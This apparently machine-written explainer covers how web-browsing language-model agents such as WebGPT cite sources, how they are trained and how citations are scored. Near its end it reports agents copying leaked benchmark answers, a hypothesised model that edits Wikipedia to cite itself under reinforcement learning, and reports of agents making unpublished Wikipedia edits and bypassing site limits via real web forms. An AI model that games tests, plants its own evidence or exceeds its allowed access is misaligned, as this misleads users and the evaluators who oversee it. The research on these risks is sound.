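# Language-model agents that browse the web and cite their sources: action interfaces, training and factual grounding

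## How a browsing agent answers a question, and what its citations can show

A browsing agent is a language model that answers a question by searching the web, reading some of the results and writing a reply that cites its sources. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI built an early one by giving GPT-3 a text-only web browser. Chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok now do much the same for millions of people. Deep research systems extend this approach by running many searches and writing a long cited report, often with several agents sharing the work.

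The agent cites sources so that readers can check its answer. How much a reader can conclude from a citation depends on how the agent found its evidence and on what counts as support for a claim.

### The loop

The agent starts with a question and a set of commands, such as commands to run a search or open a page. These commands and what they return make up its action interface. The model writes a command (an action), and ordinary software carries it out and returns text (an observation), such as a list of search results or part of a page. The model reads each observation and writes another command, until it writes an answer with markers that point to its sources. The full sequence of actions and observations, from question to answer, is the trajectory.

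*AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak et al., 2026) describes a Microsoft system for searching company documents. Its search command accepts up to five queries at once and returns at most ten results for each. Each result has a title, a reference number and a snippet, which is a short extract of the document. The model can then use the reference number to call "find", which looks for keywords inside one document and returns up to two passages per keyword, or "open", which shows a window of 1,800 lines. A run ends when the model writes its answer. If it hasn't answered after 15 rounds, the software forces it to answer from what it has found.

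On the open web, the runs are often short. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. When the agents searched, the median number of queries per prompt ranged from two (Claude) to four (Grok), though some prompts led to far more than ten. The agents condensed long prompts into short queries, and later queries reused words from earlier results. Whether an agent searches at all also depends partly on the model, and models differ widely. On the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat ran searches for 140 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825.

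This loop does not ensure that every sentence of the answer comes from the pages, since the model also draws on what it learned in training. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), who built a citing system called GopherCite at DeepMind, acknowledge in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* that their method does not guarantee that the displayed quote is the reason the model made the claim. A citation therefore lets the reader check a sentence but does not show where the model got it.

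### Searching once and searching repeatedly

The older way to connect a model to documents is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software matches the question against an index and pastes the best passages into the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version as retrieving once and generating once. GopherCite worked this way, with Google as its index. It sent Google the user's question unchanged and gave the model long excerpts from the resulting pages.

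The weakness shows on questions with more than one step. Suppose someone asks who was mayor of the town where a certain inventor died. The second query needs the town's name, which the first query has to find. A browsing agent can read the first result and search again. Under the distinction in *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026), the model in the loop decides which queries to run, how many to run, and whether the results are good enough.

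Suresh and colleagues measured the difference on BRIGHT, a test of finding the right document for hard questions from the Stack Exchange forums. A single search scored 8.4% on recall@1 (roughly, how often the right document comes out on top). The full loop, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model, scored 49.6% and used 52,300 tokens of text per question, compared with 20,400. This sixfold gain somewhat overstates the loop's advantage, because the underlying company search engine sacrifices quality for speed. The best conventional retriever in the comparison scored 27.8%, so the loop scored about 1.8 times as high as a good single search.

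In an earlier experiment, by contrast, searching made answers worse. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, compared letting that year's ChatGPT search while it wrote with giving it five passages at the start. With search, its score for correct answers on ambiguous factual questions fell from 40.4 to 32.4, and the share of its sentences supported by the citations fell from 74% to 58%. The model was weak by present standards, but the interface was also restrictive because searches covered only the 100 passages already retrieved for the question, and each passage was removed from the model's context after one further action. The experiment cannot show how much each of these contributed to the decline.

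### Four things that can be wrong with a citation

When a sentence is followed by a link, the linked page may not exist, may be off topic, or may be on topic without supporting the claim. The claim may also be false, whether or not the page supports it.

Researchers test for different things when they check whether a citation exists. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) requires that the citation point to a document the agent retrieved. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, check whether the web address returns readable content, so a real page behind a paywall fails the test.

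Readers are most easily misled when a cited page is on the right topic but doesn't support the claim. In an example from *SEVA* (2026), the claim is that a study involved 500 participants from 12 countries, but the source describes 500 volunteers from 8. A reader who skims the source will find the right study and the right number of people, and could miss the discrepancy. Automated graders have trouble with the same kind of case. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compares language models as judges, and they disagreed about relevance most often when a source had the right topic and the wrong facts. Onweller and colleagues score topic and support separately. In the reports they tested from leading models, more than 80% of citations were on topic, but only 39–77% passed their "Fact Check", which tests whether the cited page supports the claim, not whether the claim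 is true.

A definition of support should let two people who apply it reach the same judgment. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual definition, in which a source P supports a statement s if an ordinary listener would accept the sentence "According to P, s". Its main example is an encyclopedia paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release of his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, in November 1968. The paragraph never gives his age, but it supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out, because the listener can work that out from the dates. The test is harder to apply when support depends on what the listener already knows. A source that gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films supports "the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558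 minutes" only for a listener who knows that those three films are the trilogy.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately do not require an attributed statement to be true, so an answer can be supported by its source and still be false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan, and raters marked the answer as supported. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them, citing a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Menick and colleagues had raters judge one set of GopherCite's answers in two ways, using TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions. When raters saw the quotes, they judged 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported. When they saw reference answers instead of the quotes, they judged 22.2% truthful and informative.

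This error occurs partly because hardly anyone publishes a page denying that Red Bull makes wings grow, so a system that must quote a source has nothing to quote for the true answer. GopherCite got the answer right where debunking pages do exist, as for the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains.

People can also plant false evidence on the web. In 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a blog post ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, based on a South Dakota championship that does not exist. Futurism reported that within a day Google's Gemini and AI Overviews and OpenAI's ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, while Anthropic's Claude was not fooled. An answer citing that post would have a working link to a relevant page that fully supports the answer's false claim.

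A claim can also be true but unsupported, as when a model recalls a fact from training and cites a page that does not contain it. Even a page that supports the claim can be a poor source, such as a personal wellness blog cited on a medical question. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) scored 761,495 citations on fidelity to the source, suitability of the source type, and fit between the source's purpose and the user's. The share that failed all three was 0.42%, the rate expected if the failures were independent. Checking for one kind of failure is therefore little help in detecting the others.

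### Citation recall and citation precision

Researchers mostly grade a whole answer by counting its supported claims. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures. Citation recall is the share of sentences needing a citation that are fully supported by their cited sources. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to.

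| Sentence | Pages cited | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| George Harrison played lead guitar in the Beatles. | A, B | Both pages support it |
| His first solo album was *Wonderwall Music*. | A | A supports it |
| He was 25 when it came out. | A | A supports it, by subtraction |
| It sold well in Britain. | C | C has nothing on sales |
| Would you like to hear about his later albums? | none | Needs no citation |

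Four sentences need a citation and three have full support, so recall is 3/4, or 75%. Four of the answer's five citations support their sentence, so precision is 4/5, or 80%. Some papers combine the two into a single score, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum, or 77% here. Either measure alone is easy to game. An answer could have high recall if it cited a huge number of pages after each sentence, or perfect precision if it had one good citation and left twenty other claims uncited.

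Papers differ on which sentences need a citation and which citations count, and these choices change the scores. Liu and colleagues require a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic". Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, first have a language model judge which sentences need a citation, and drop the rest. Liu and colleagues count only the citations inside a sentence, whereas Onweller and colleagues let a citation at the end of a passage cover all the uncited sentences before it. A paragraph of three sentences with one good citation at the end has a recall of one third under the first rule, and could have full recall under the second.

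Precision is the harder of the two to define. Suppose the sentence "Cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol" is followed by citations to two pages on cardiovascular health and one on cholesterol. No page supports the whole sentence, but together they do. Liu and colleagues credit partial support when the citations jointly support the whole sentence, so precision is 100%. Gao and colleagues give a citation no credit if it doesn't support the sentence by itself and the other citations support the sentence without it. Either cardiovascular page could be removed without losing support, so both score zero and precision is 33%. They also give no credit to any citation on a sentence that lacks full support. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the output of one model, gpt-3.5-turbo, under both Gao and colleagues' definition and its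 own. Precision was 39.5% under the first and 72.3% under the second.

An answer can score high on both measures and still be poor. Gao and colleagues tried returning only the first two sentences of the top retrieved passage, citing that passage, and got almost perfect citation scores. Their separate correctness score was low because two sentences covered too little of the answer. Omission is harder to catch because, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out, a claim that a report leaves out or states too vaguely to check is never counted.

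### Training terms

A browsing agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next action given what it has seen so far. In practice, the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and training changes those probabilities.

In behaviour cloning, people answer questions using the same commands as the agent, and the model learns to predict their recorded action at each step. This teaches the model the format of the commands and a reasonable way of working, but does not directly optimise the quality of its answers.

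A reward model is a second model that scores answers. It is trained on comparisons in which people see two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and it learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. In WebGPT, if answer X scores d points above answer Y, the predicted chance that a person prefers X is 1/(1 + e<sup>−d</sup>), which is 50% when d is 0 and about 73% when d is 1. The simplest way to use a reward model is rejection sampling, also called best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the policy unchanged.

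Reinforcement learning changes the policy by making the actions in well-rewarded attempts more likely. The agent attempts a question and receives a number called the reward. This can come from a reward model, or it can be an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Outcome rewards are easy to produce because they need only questions with known answers.

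A reward of 1 means little without knowing how hard the question was. One widely used method, PPO, trains an additional model to estimate the reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without that model and compares several attempts at the same question. Each attempt's advantage, the number that decides how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

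If one of four attempts is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct attempt gets +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If all four succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. With a pure outcome reward, the +1.73 applies to the whole successful attempt, including any pointless searches and any citation that does not support its sentence.

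## The commands of WebGPT's text browser

WebGPT's action interface has ten commands. Nakano and colleagues needed an interface that people could use too, because the model would learn from recordings of people answering questions. Most commands therefore match something a person does in an ordinary browser.

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search (a query) | Sends the query to Microsoft's Bing and shows a page of results |
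| Clicked on link (a number) | Opens the page behind that link |
| Find in page (some text) | Scrolls to the next place where the text occurs |
| Quote (some text) | Stores the text as a reference, if it occurs on the current page |
| Scrolled down (1, 2 or 3) | Moves down the page by that many steps |
| Scrolled up (1, 2 or 3) | Moves up the page by that many steps |
| Top | Returns to the start of the page |
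| Back | Returns to the previous page |
| End: Answer | Ends browsing and starts the answering phase |
| End: Nonsense or Controversial | Ends the run without an answer |

Earlier work on question answering had concentrated on building better retrieval systems. Nakano and colleagues instead used Bing, which already covered many up-to-date pages, so they could focus on how to use a search engine, which people do well and a model can imitate. The model could scroll two or three steps at once to save actions. People scrolled one step at a time, and the researchers merged their repeated scrolls in the recordings.

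The model can reach a page only through a search or a link, because no command opens a web address directly. It therefore cannot cite a page whose address it has made up.

### What the model receives at each step

At each step the model receives one block of text and must reply with one command. The block contains, from top to bottom, the question, the quotes stored so far, a list of past actions, the title of the current page, the model's position on the page, the text at that position and the number of actions left. Nakano and colleagues give an example for the question "How can I train the crows in my neighborhood to bring me gifts?" The model has run a search, opened a blog post about gifts from crows, stored a quote and gone back to the search results, and it has 96 actions left.

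The next step begins with a fresh context that contains only a new block. This block keeps the stored quotes but reduces the rest of the run to a list of commands, with the words of each search and the title of each page opened. If the model reads a page about what crows eat and goes back without quoting anything, the next block shows that it opened the page but not what the page said.

The model can therefore take notes only by copying quotes. The interface has no command for writing down a plan, a doubt about a source or the reason for a search. The people who made the recordings could remember such things, so the researchers showed the list of past actions only to the model. Some of the choices the model learned to imitate may have depended on memories missing from the list.

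If the model writes anything other than a valid command, the software ignores the text but still counts it as an action. Nakano and colleagues allowed 100 actions in their evaluations, so each invalid command used up only 1% of the total. During reinforcement learning they chose the limit at random between 20 and 100, so an invalid command could use up as much as 5%.

### Turning web pages into text

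When the model clicks a link, a script downloads the page and simplifies it with Readability.js, a Mozilla program that removes menus and other clutter. A converter then turns the rest into plain text. It marks superscripts with a caret, so that 10<sup>6</sup> becomes 10^6 and not 106. It replaces each image with the word "Image" and the image's alternative text, the short description that some pages include for blind readers. If a chart has no description, the model receives only the word "Image". The software also extracts text from PDFs. The model receives an error message if a page fails to load or the software cannot convert a file.

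The software keeps links in the text, numbers them from 0, and shows each one as its number, wording and domain (the name of the website it leads to) in unusual brackets. It omits the domain if the link stays on the same website. The domain distinguishes a link to a university from a link to a shop before the model clicks. The model follows a link by writing its number. If a page contains the same unusual brackets, the software replaces them with similar characters so that ordinary text isn't mistaken for a link. Search results have the same format, with a snippet under each numbered link.

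On a long page, the model sees only one part at a time and can scroll or use "find in page" to reach the rest. The find command ignores capitalization and link markings but otherwise matches only the exact text, so a search for "presents" will miss a paragraph that only uses the word "gifts".

### Quoting and writing the answer

To store evidence, the model writes "Quote" followed by the passage. The software searches the current page for the passage, ignoring capital letters, spacing and link markings, and records it with the page's title and domain only if it finds a match. For a long passage, the model can write just the opening and closing words with a dash between them.

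The model thus chooses what goes into the reference list but doesn't write it. A language model that writes references from memory can invent a plausible title for a nonexistent article or attribute a made-up quotation to a real author. WebGPT can't do either in its reference list, because the titles and domains come from pages that the browser loaded, and the software has matched every extract to its page.

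Browsing ends when the model chooses to answer, runs out of actions, or reaches the limit on the total length of its quotes. If it has stored at least one quote, the answering phase begins. The prompt now contains only the question and the numbered quotes, each with its page's title and domain. The model can no longer see its past actions or return to the pages. It writes its answer from this prompt and cites the quotes by number.

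The model can also end a run without answering, but only by marking the question as nonsense or controversial. It has no equivalent command for a sensible question on which the search found nothing good. The model could admit this in its answer, but the software does not require it to, and one weak quote is enough to start the answering phase.

The matching rule applies to the reference list, not to the answer. In the answer, the model can misstate a quote, put invented words in quotation marks, attach the wrong reference number to a sentence or add an uncited claim from its training. According to Nakano and colleagues, WebGPT's mistakes are typically errors in paraphrasing or combining information, not wild inventions.

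The paper includes a full answer, with its quotes, to the question of why we consider certain words "bad". The model stored five quotes from three websites, but the answer cites only two of them, both from one page of Vermont Public Radio, so a reader who glanced at the reference list would think the answer drew on all three websites. The paraphrase is mostly faithful but a little too firm. It turns the radio page's remark that a single answer is hard to give into a claim that there isn't one. It also presents as fact the observation that bad words tend to concern things we don't like to discuss in public, which the page credits to Benjamin Bergen, a cognitive scientist.

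An accurate quote can also mislead if the model leaves out a following sentence that retracts it. A reader of the reference list won't notice the omission unless they find the original page. The stored title and domain also don't show who wrote the quoted text. In the crow example, the search snippet for the blog continues into its readers' comments. If the model quoted one of those comments, the reference would show the blog's name.

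The matching rule also does not check whether a source is reliable. When asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, WebGPT answered that you can make a wish come true "by the power of thought". Nakano and colleagues use this example to show that the model sometimes quotes highly unreliable sources. They also warn that their training, in which people judge an answer by its references, encourages the model to pick quotes those people will find convincing, even if the quotes do not fairly represent the evidence.

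### A complete run, as an illustration

The first four steps of the illustrative run below follow the crow example in the paper. The later steps, the blog "My Garden Crows" and the final answer are invented.

| Step | Command | Result | Actions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search: how to train crows to bring you gifts | A page of numbered results | 99 |
| 2 | Clicked on link 1 | Opens the blog post "Gifts From Crows" | 98 |
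| 3 | Quote: Many animals — gifts to humans | The text matches, and the software stores it as quote 1 | 97 |
| 4 | Back | The search results again | 96 |
| 5 | Search: what to feed wild crows | A new page of results | 95 |
| 6 | Clicked on link 0 | Opens "My Garden Crows" | 94 |
| 7 | Find in page: peanuts | Scrolls to a paragraph about feeding | 93 |
| 8 | Quote: I feed them peanuts every day | No match, so the software stores nothing | 92 |
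| 9 | Quote: I put out unsalted peanuts — left me a bead | The text matches, and the software stores it as quote 2 | 91 |
| 10 | End: Answer | The answering phase begins | – |

At step 8 the model paraphrases the blog instead of copying it, so the matching rule rejects the attempt. The passage reads: "I put out unsalted peanuts every morning. After two years, one of the crows left me a bead. The others have never brought me anything." At step 9 the model copies the first two sentences correctly but leaves out the third.

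The model now receives the question and the two quotes, and writes: "Crows and their relatives are the only animals known to give gifts to humans [1]. If you put out unsalted peanuts every morning, your crows will start to bring you small objects [2]. Crows can also recognise individual human faces."

Quote 1 supports the first sentence, though the sentence may still be false. The second sentence implies that everyone's crows will bring gifts, but the evidence is one bead from one crow. A careful reader could notice this from quote 2 alone, but would have to open the blog to learn that the other crows never brought anything. The third sentence is true, but the model took it from its training and cited nothing. Both quotes are genuine, but citation recall is one in three and citation precision is one in two.

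### Blocking pages that contain the answer

Most of WebGPT's questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum whose replies are public. To stop the model from copying those replies, Nakano and colleagues removed all links to Reddit and to Quora, another question-and-answer site, from search results and web pages. They also blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question or with the reference answer, if there was one. The model received an error message instead of the page.

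This word filter is simple but imprecise. The crow question has 13 words, so the software would block any page that repeated ten of them in order, even a helpful article that used the question as a heading. But it would let through a page headed "How to train crows to bring you gifts". A question of fewer than ten words can't trigger the filter, although its reference answer still can.

Later evaluations have shown why such filters matter. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, tested three search agents from Perplexity on public tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. For about 3% of those questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the test with its answers from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. In one run, the agent worked out a different answer but replaced it with the one in the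 copy.

When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy fell by about 15% on the questions where agents had found such copies. There were so few of these questions that the score for the whole test would change by only about half a point. The effect of all leaks may be larger, because other websites also publish questions and answers. On two of the three tests, the agents also scored lower when they could see only pages older than the test. Some of that loss could come from missing useful new pages as well as leaked answers.

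Leaks can be far more common for older tests, which people have copied to many sites. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied six sets of medical questions in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, which draws on US medical licensing exams. But the agent scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaks can't have changed its score much.

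Leaked answers matter more when the model doesn't already know the answer. Wang and colleagues followed another agent, Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, step by step through questions from Indian medical entrance exams. It came across leaked answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. On those questions, its current answer was correct 19% of the time just before it found the leak and 79% just after. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because the researchers counted a step as wrong if the agent had not yet given an answer. They estimate that leaks raised scores on the tests they studied by up to 4%.

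Blocking a single website does little to prevent leaks, since Wang and colleagues found leaked questions on exam-preparation sites, on forums and in shared datasets. A curated collection of sources can also leak. Valyu, an agent that appears to search sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on the 100 MedQA questions but a leak rate of 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

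WebGPT's word filter, which matches ten words, can catch copies on any website, but it also blocks pages that contain the question without the answer. In Wang and colleagues' results, such pages did not consistently help the agent. Their more selective method used a language model to judge whether a page gave the answer away. On one set of questions, it caught 83% of the leaks that people had identified and raised no false alarms.

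Keeping a test out of a model's training data does not stop an agent from finding the answers. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out that an agent can look up the solution to a test published after its training ended. The same model may find a leaked answer in one run and miss it in the next, so Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that evaluators should record this kind of contamination alongside each score.

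### Reading without writing

WebGPT's browser can't fill in forms, so the model can't log in, post a comment or edit a page. It can affect the outside world only by sending queries to Bing and following existing links.

Nakano and colleagues give an example of the danger. If the model could use forms, it could add a claim to Wikipedia and then quote the edited page. The quote would match and the reference would look reliable. None of the people in the recordings would have done this, but a model might do it by chance during reinforcement learning, and the reward would then reinforce the behavior. The matching rule would not prevent this, because it tests only whether the words are on the page, not who put them there.

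The researchers considered the risk from WebGPT very low because it could not fill in web forms and was far from capable of getting around that limit. They argued that more capable models should require stronger proof of safety before getting access to the web, even during training. They also suggested tripwire tests, which give a model a chance to misbehave so that developers can catch the behaviour early.

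Later agents have done more than read web pages. In October, Greig (2026) reported in *Wikimedia Foundation* that the foundation behind Wikipedia had found unpublished edits to its pages by OpenAI agents. Some of these edits seemed designed to make a citation tool fetch data from other websites, not to create a false source. The same month, Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Claude had submitted real web forms and that Anthropic had cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

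## How WebGPT was trained, and what it learned

GPT-3 could already read and summarise a passage, but it could not operate WebGPT's browser because it did not know the commands. To teach it, Nakano and colleagues built a graphical version of the browser and recorded people using it to answer questions. This version showed almost the same information that the model received as text and allowed the same actions, so everything a person did corresponded to a command the model could write. Each recording therefore provided a series of training examples that paired what the model would have seen with what the person did next. Recordings from an ordinary browser would have included steps the model could not take, such as filling in a form.

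### The people and the data

The researchers collected 6,209 demonstrations, in which a person browsed and wrote an answer with references, and 21,548 comparisons, in which a person chose between two answers to the same question. More than 90% of the questions in each set came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), and the rest included trivia and school science. A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, for totals of roughly 1,550 and 3,600 hours.

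Fifty-six contractors, most with a university degree, did the work, and five of them did about half of it, so WebGPT's training largely reflects the preferences of a few people. The labellers often disagreed, with two of them giving the same verdict on a pair of answers about 73% of the time. This figure counts half an agreement when only one of the two called a tie.

### How labellers judged an answer

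A labeller read the first answer with its quotes, rated how trustworthy its sources were, and marked each claim for support and relevance. After doing the same for the second answer, the labeller compared the two on several qualities and gave an overall verdict.

Nakano and colleagues counted a claim as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. They did not ask labellers to research the claims themselves, which would have been difficult and subjective. Rashkin and colleagues' definition, by contrast, requires a source even for common knowledge but does not require the source to be reliable.

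The instructions ranked the criteria for the overall verdict. Unsupported information mattered most, followed by whether the answer addressed the main question, then whether it contained other useful information. Citation errors and coherence shared fourth place. An answer that attached a well-supported claim to the wrong quote could therefore still win easily.

The researchers used only the overall verdict in training, and they merged "much better" with "better". The model therefore received the same signal whether an answer won because its rival contained an invented fact or because the answer itself read more smoothly. They also tried training the reward model to predict some of the detailed ratings, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. For most of the project, labellers could skip the detailed steps, including marking the claims one by one, in nine comparisons out of ten.

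### Four training methods

Nakano and colleagues used GPT-3 models of 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. They began with behaviour cloning, making two to five passes through the demonstrations, depending on the model. They used the reward model's scores for the answers to decide when to stop, because these scores usually kept improving after the model had stopped getting better at predicting people's commands.

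The reward model started as a copy of the cloned model. The researchers removed its last layer, which produces text, and trained it to produce a single number, *r*, from a question and an answer with its quotes. As before, if one answer scores *d* points higher than another, the predicted chance that a labeller prefers it is 1/(1 + e<sup>−d</sup>), or about 73% for one point. Adding ten points to every score would not change these predictions, because they depend only on the difference between scores.

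Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the answer the labeller chose. If the scores differ by one point, the loss is 0.31 when the labeller chose the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 when the labeller chose the other. When the labeller judged the answers equal, the target probability is 50%, which pulls the two scores together. This method follows *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), which used it to train models that summarise Reddit posts.

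The reward model never sees the web pages, so it cannot tell when a quote is misleading out of context.

Reinforcement learning started from the cloned model and used a new set of questions. The total reward for a run is

reward = r − 0.02 × Σ log(p<sub>new</sub> / p<sub>cloned</sub>).

The sum runs over every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model writes. For each token, p<sub>new</sub> is the probability that the model being trained gave it, and p<sub>cloned</sub> is the probability that the original cloned model gives it. The average of this sum is the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from the old one, in units called nats. When the researchers stopped training the largest model, it had moved about 12 nats, and the penalty subtracted only about a quarter of a point per run.

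The penalty is there because a reward model only approximates what people like. Stiennon and colleagues optimised summarising models more and more strongly against a reward model, and had people judge the summaries. A little optimisation improved them. With much more, people liked the summaries less while the predicted preference stayed high, and eventually the reward model scored summaries higher when people liked them less.

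Reinforcement learning trained the model on writing answers more often than on browsing. After each full run of browsing and writing, the model wrote 15 more answers from the same quotes. These were added because differences in writing explained slightly more of the variation in score than differences in browsing, even though writing took far fewer steps. The extra answers roughly halved the number of full runs that training needed.

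The main WebGPT models used behaviour cloning and rejection sampling, without reinforcement learning. The researchers generated 4, 16 or 64 answers to each question for rejection sampling, so each final answer took more compute.

### The results in 2021

| Comparison | How people judged it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 against the people who made the demonstrations | Labellers saw references and followed the full instructions | WebGPT preferred 56% of the time |
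| Best-of-64 against the top-voted Reddit answer | New contractors saw no references and had brief instructions | WebGPT preferred 69% of the time |
| Best-of-64 against the cloned model alone | People compared two model answers | Best-of-64 preferred 68% of the time |
| Reinforcement learning against the cloned model alone | People compared two model answers | Reinforcement learning preferred 58% of the time |
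| Best-of-64 on TruthfulQA | People marked short answers | 75% true, 54% true and informative |

All five results are for the 175-billion-parameter model. They show what GPT-3 could do with a browser in 2021 and are weak evidence about current agents, which use far stronger models.

The 56% preference for the model's answers over its demonstrators' answers suggests that the model learned something from the comparisons that it could not learn from the demonstrations. A perfect imitator would be preferred about half the time, although Nakano and colleagues note that it might do a little better by making fewer random mistakes. OpenAI described the factual accuracy of the two sets of answers as similar, so the model's advantage probably came from other qualities, such as usefulness or coherence.

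The 69% is harder to interpret because many Reddit questions get only a few careless replies, and people go to that forum for a simple explanation in someone's own words, which the judges were not looking for. One strength of this comparison is that judges were instructed to use a search engine to check any claim that wasn't obvious, so they could find evidence that the model had not chosen.

On TruthfulQA, an answer such as "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. One version of GPT-3 gave that reply to 49% of the questions, whereas WebGPT almost always attempted an answer. The better measure is therefore the share of answers that are both true and informative, on which WebGPT beat every version of GPT-3 but did worse than people. The researchers cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens and deleted any unfinished sentence, which left about 3% of the answers empty, and these also counted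 as true.

### Why rejection sampling beat reinforcement learning

Both methods used the same reward model, but rejection sampling gained more from it. By the formula above, a 68% preference corresponds to a lead of 0.75 points and a 58% preference to 0.32. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the score by only about 0.13. If that trend continued, the researchers would have needed more than 300,000 demonstrations to match the gain from rejection sampling.

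Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why rejection sampling may have worked better than reinforcement learning, though they did not test them separately. Rejection sampling uses more computing power on each question. It also suits the web, where the model can't tell what a page contains before opening it. With 64 attempts, the model can visit many more sites, and the reward model evaluates what it found after the browsing is done. Rejection sampling also avoids the extensive tuning of settings that reinforcement learning requires.

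Their remaining explanation is that the reward model was trained mostly on answers from cloned models, with or without rejection sampling, so its scores may have been easier to inflate with the different kinds of answers that reinforcement learning produces. By a formula that Stiennon and colleagues use, picking the best of *n* answers moves the output by log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* nats, which is about 3.2 for 64 answers. Reinforcement learning moved the model almost four times as far for less than half the gain, which fits this explanation.

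Combining reinforcement learning with rejection sampling was hardly better than rejection sampling alone. Reinforcement learning makes a model's attempts more alike, which leaves rejection sampling less to choose from. Much of the initial gap between the reinforcement-learning model and the cloned model also disappeared when the researchers tuned the cloned model more carefully.

### Two kinds of false statement

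Nakano and colleagues divide a model's false statements by their cause. Imitative falsehoods are those that the training objective encourages, so they would remain even with unlimited data and computing power. For example, a model trained to predict web text will repeat a popular myth because the myth is common in that text. Non-imitative falsehoods, such as an invented but plausible date, occur when the model fails at its objective.

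WebGPT seems to have produced fewer imitative falsehoods than GPT-3. GPT-3 answered a question about what happens if you smash a mirror by saying that you will have seven years of bad luck, while WebGPT said that you might cut yourself and annoy people. The researchers credit Bing, which filters out some poor pages, and their instructions to prefer trustworthy sources. WebGPT still relied on bad sources for some TruthfulQA questions, including the one about wishes coming true. The researchers suspect that it was trained on too few such questions, since nearly all its training questions came from ELI5, and they suggest adding questions chosen to make it fail.

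Unreliable pages still mislead agents much stronger than WebGPT. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) describes tests that put one false article at the top of the search results and kept the true articles available. GPT-4o read the false article, stopped searching and gave the article's false figure with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure. *DRNOISE* (2026) reports that a single plausible false document can mislead deep research systems, sometimes after they have retrieved the evidence against it.

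The researchers believe, on indirect evidence, that WebGPT also produced fewer non-imitative falsehoods, but they did not measure this because labellers found subtle inventions hard to spot. That difficulty also makes the distinction between imitative and non-imitative falsehoods less clear. WebGPT's typical error was a slightly wrong paraphrase of a real quote. If labellers regularly miss such errors and prefer the smoother sentence, the reward model learns to score that sentence higher. The objective then encourages the error, so more training will not remove it.

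### Accepting the question's premise

Nakano and colleagues write that WebGPT usually accepts the assumptions in a question. To test this, they asked a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each of ten conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions. For the moon landing, the questions were "Could the moon landing really be fake?", "When did the moon landing happen?" and "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" Three sizes of WebGPT each answered all 60 questions. The researchers marked an answer as inaccurate if they could not easily verify more than about a quarter of its main claims.

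Affirming questions tended to get more inaccurate answers, but the researchers call this evidence only suggestive because the sample was small. The questions also differ in difficulty. The neutral question about the moon landing can be answered with a date, while the affirming one requires the model to reject the question and explain why.

The same experiment partly contradicts the claim that WebGPT accepts the assumptions in its questions. All three models rejected the false belief more often than they endorsed it, and this tendency was stronger in the larger models. The researchers found no clear sign that the wording of the question affected it.

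The model also makes assumptions when the question contains none. Of 64 answers the cloned model gave to "What does a wedding look like?", 20 contained the word "America" or "American", and only four focused on another named culture. Eight said that there is no standard wedding, but seven of those still included typically Western details. The answer with the highest reward score said that there is no typical *American* wedding. Rejection sampling would have chosen that answer, so it would not have corrected the assumption.

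### Choosing evidence that convinces labellers

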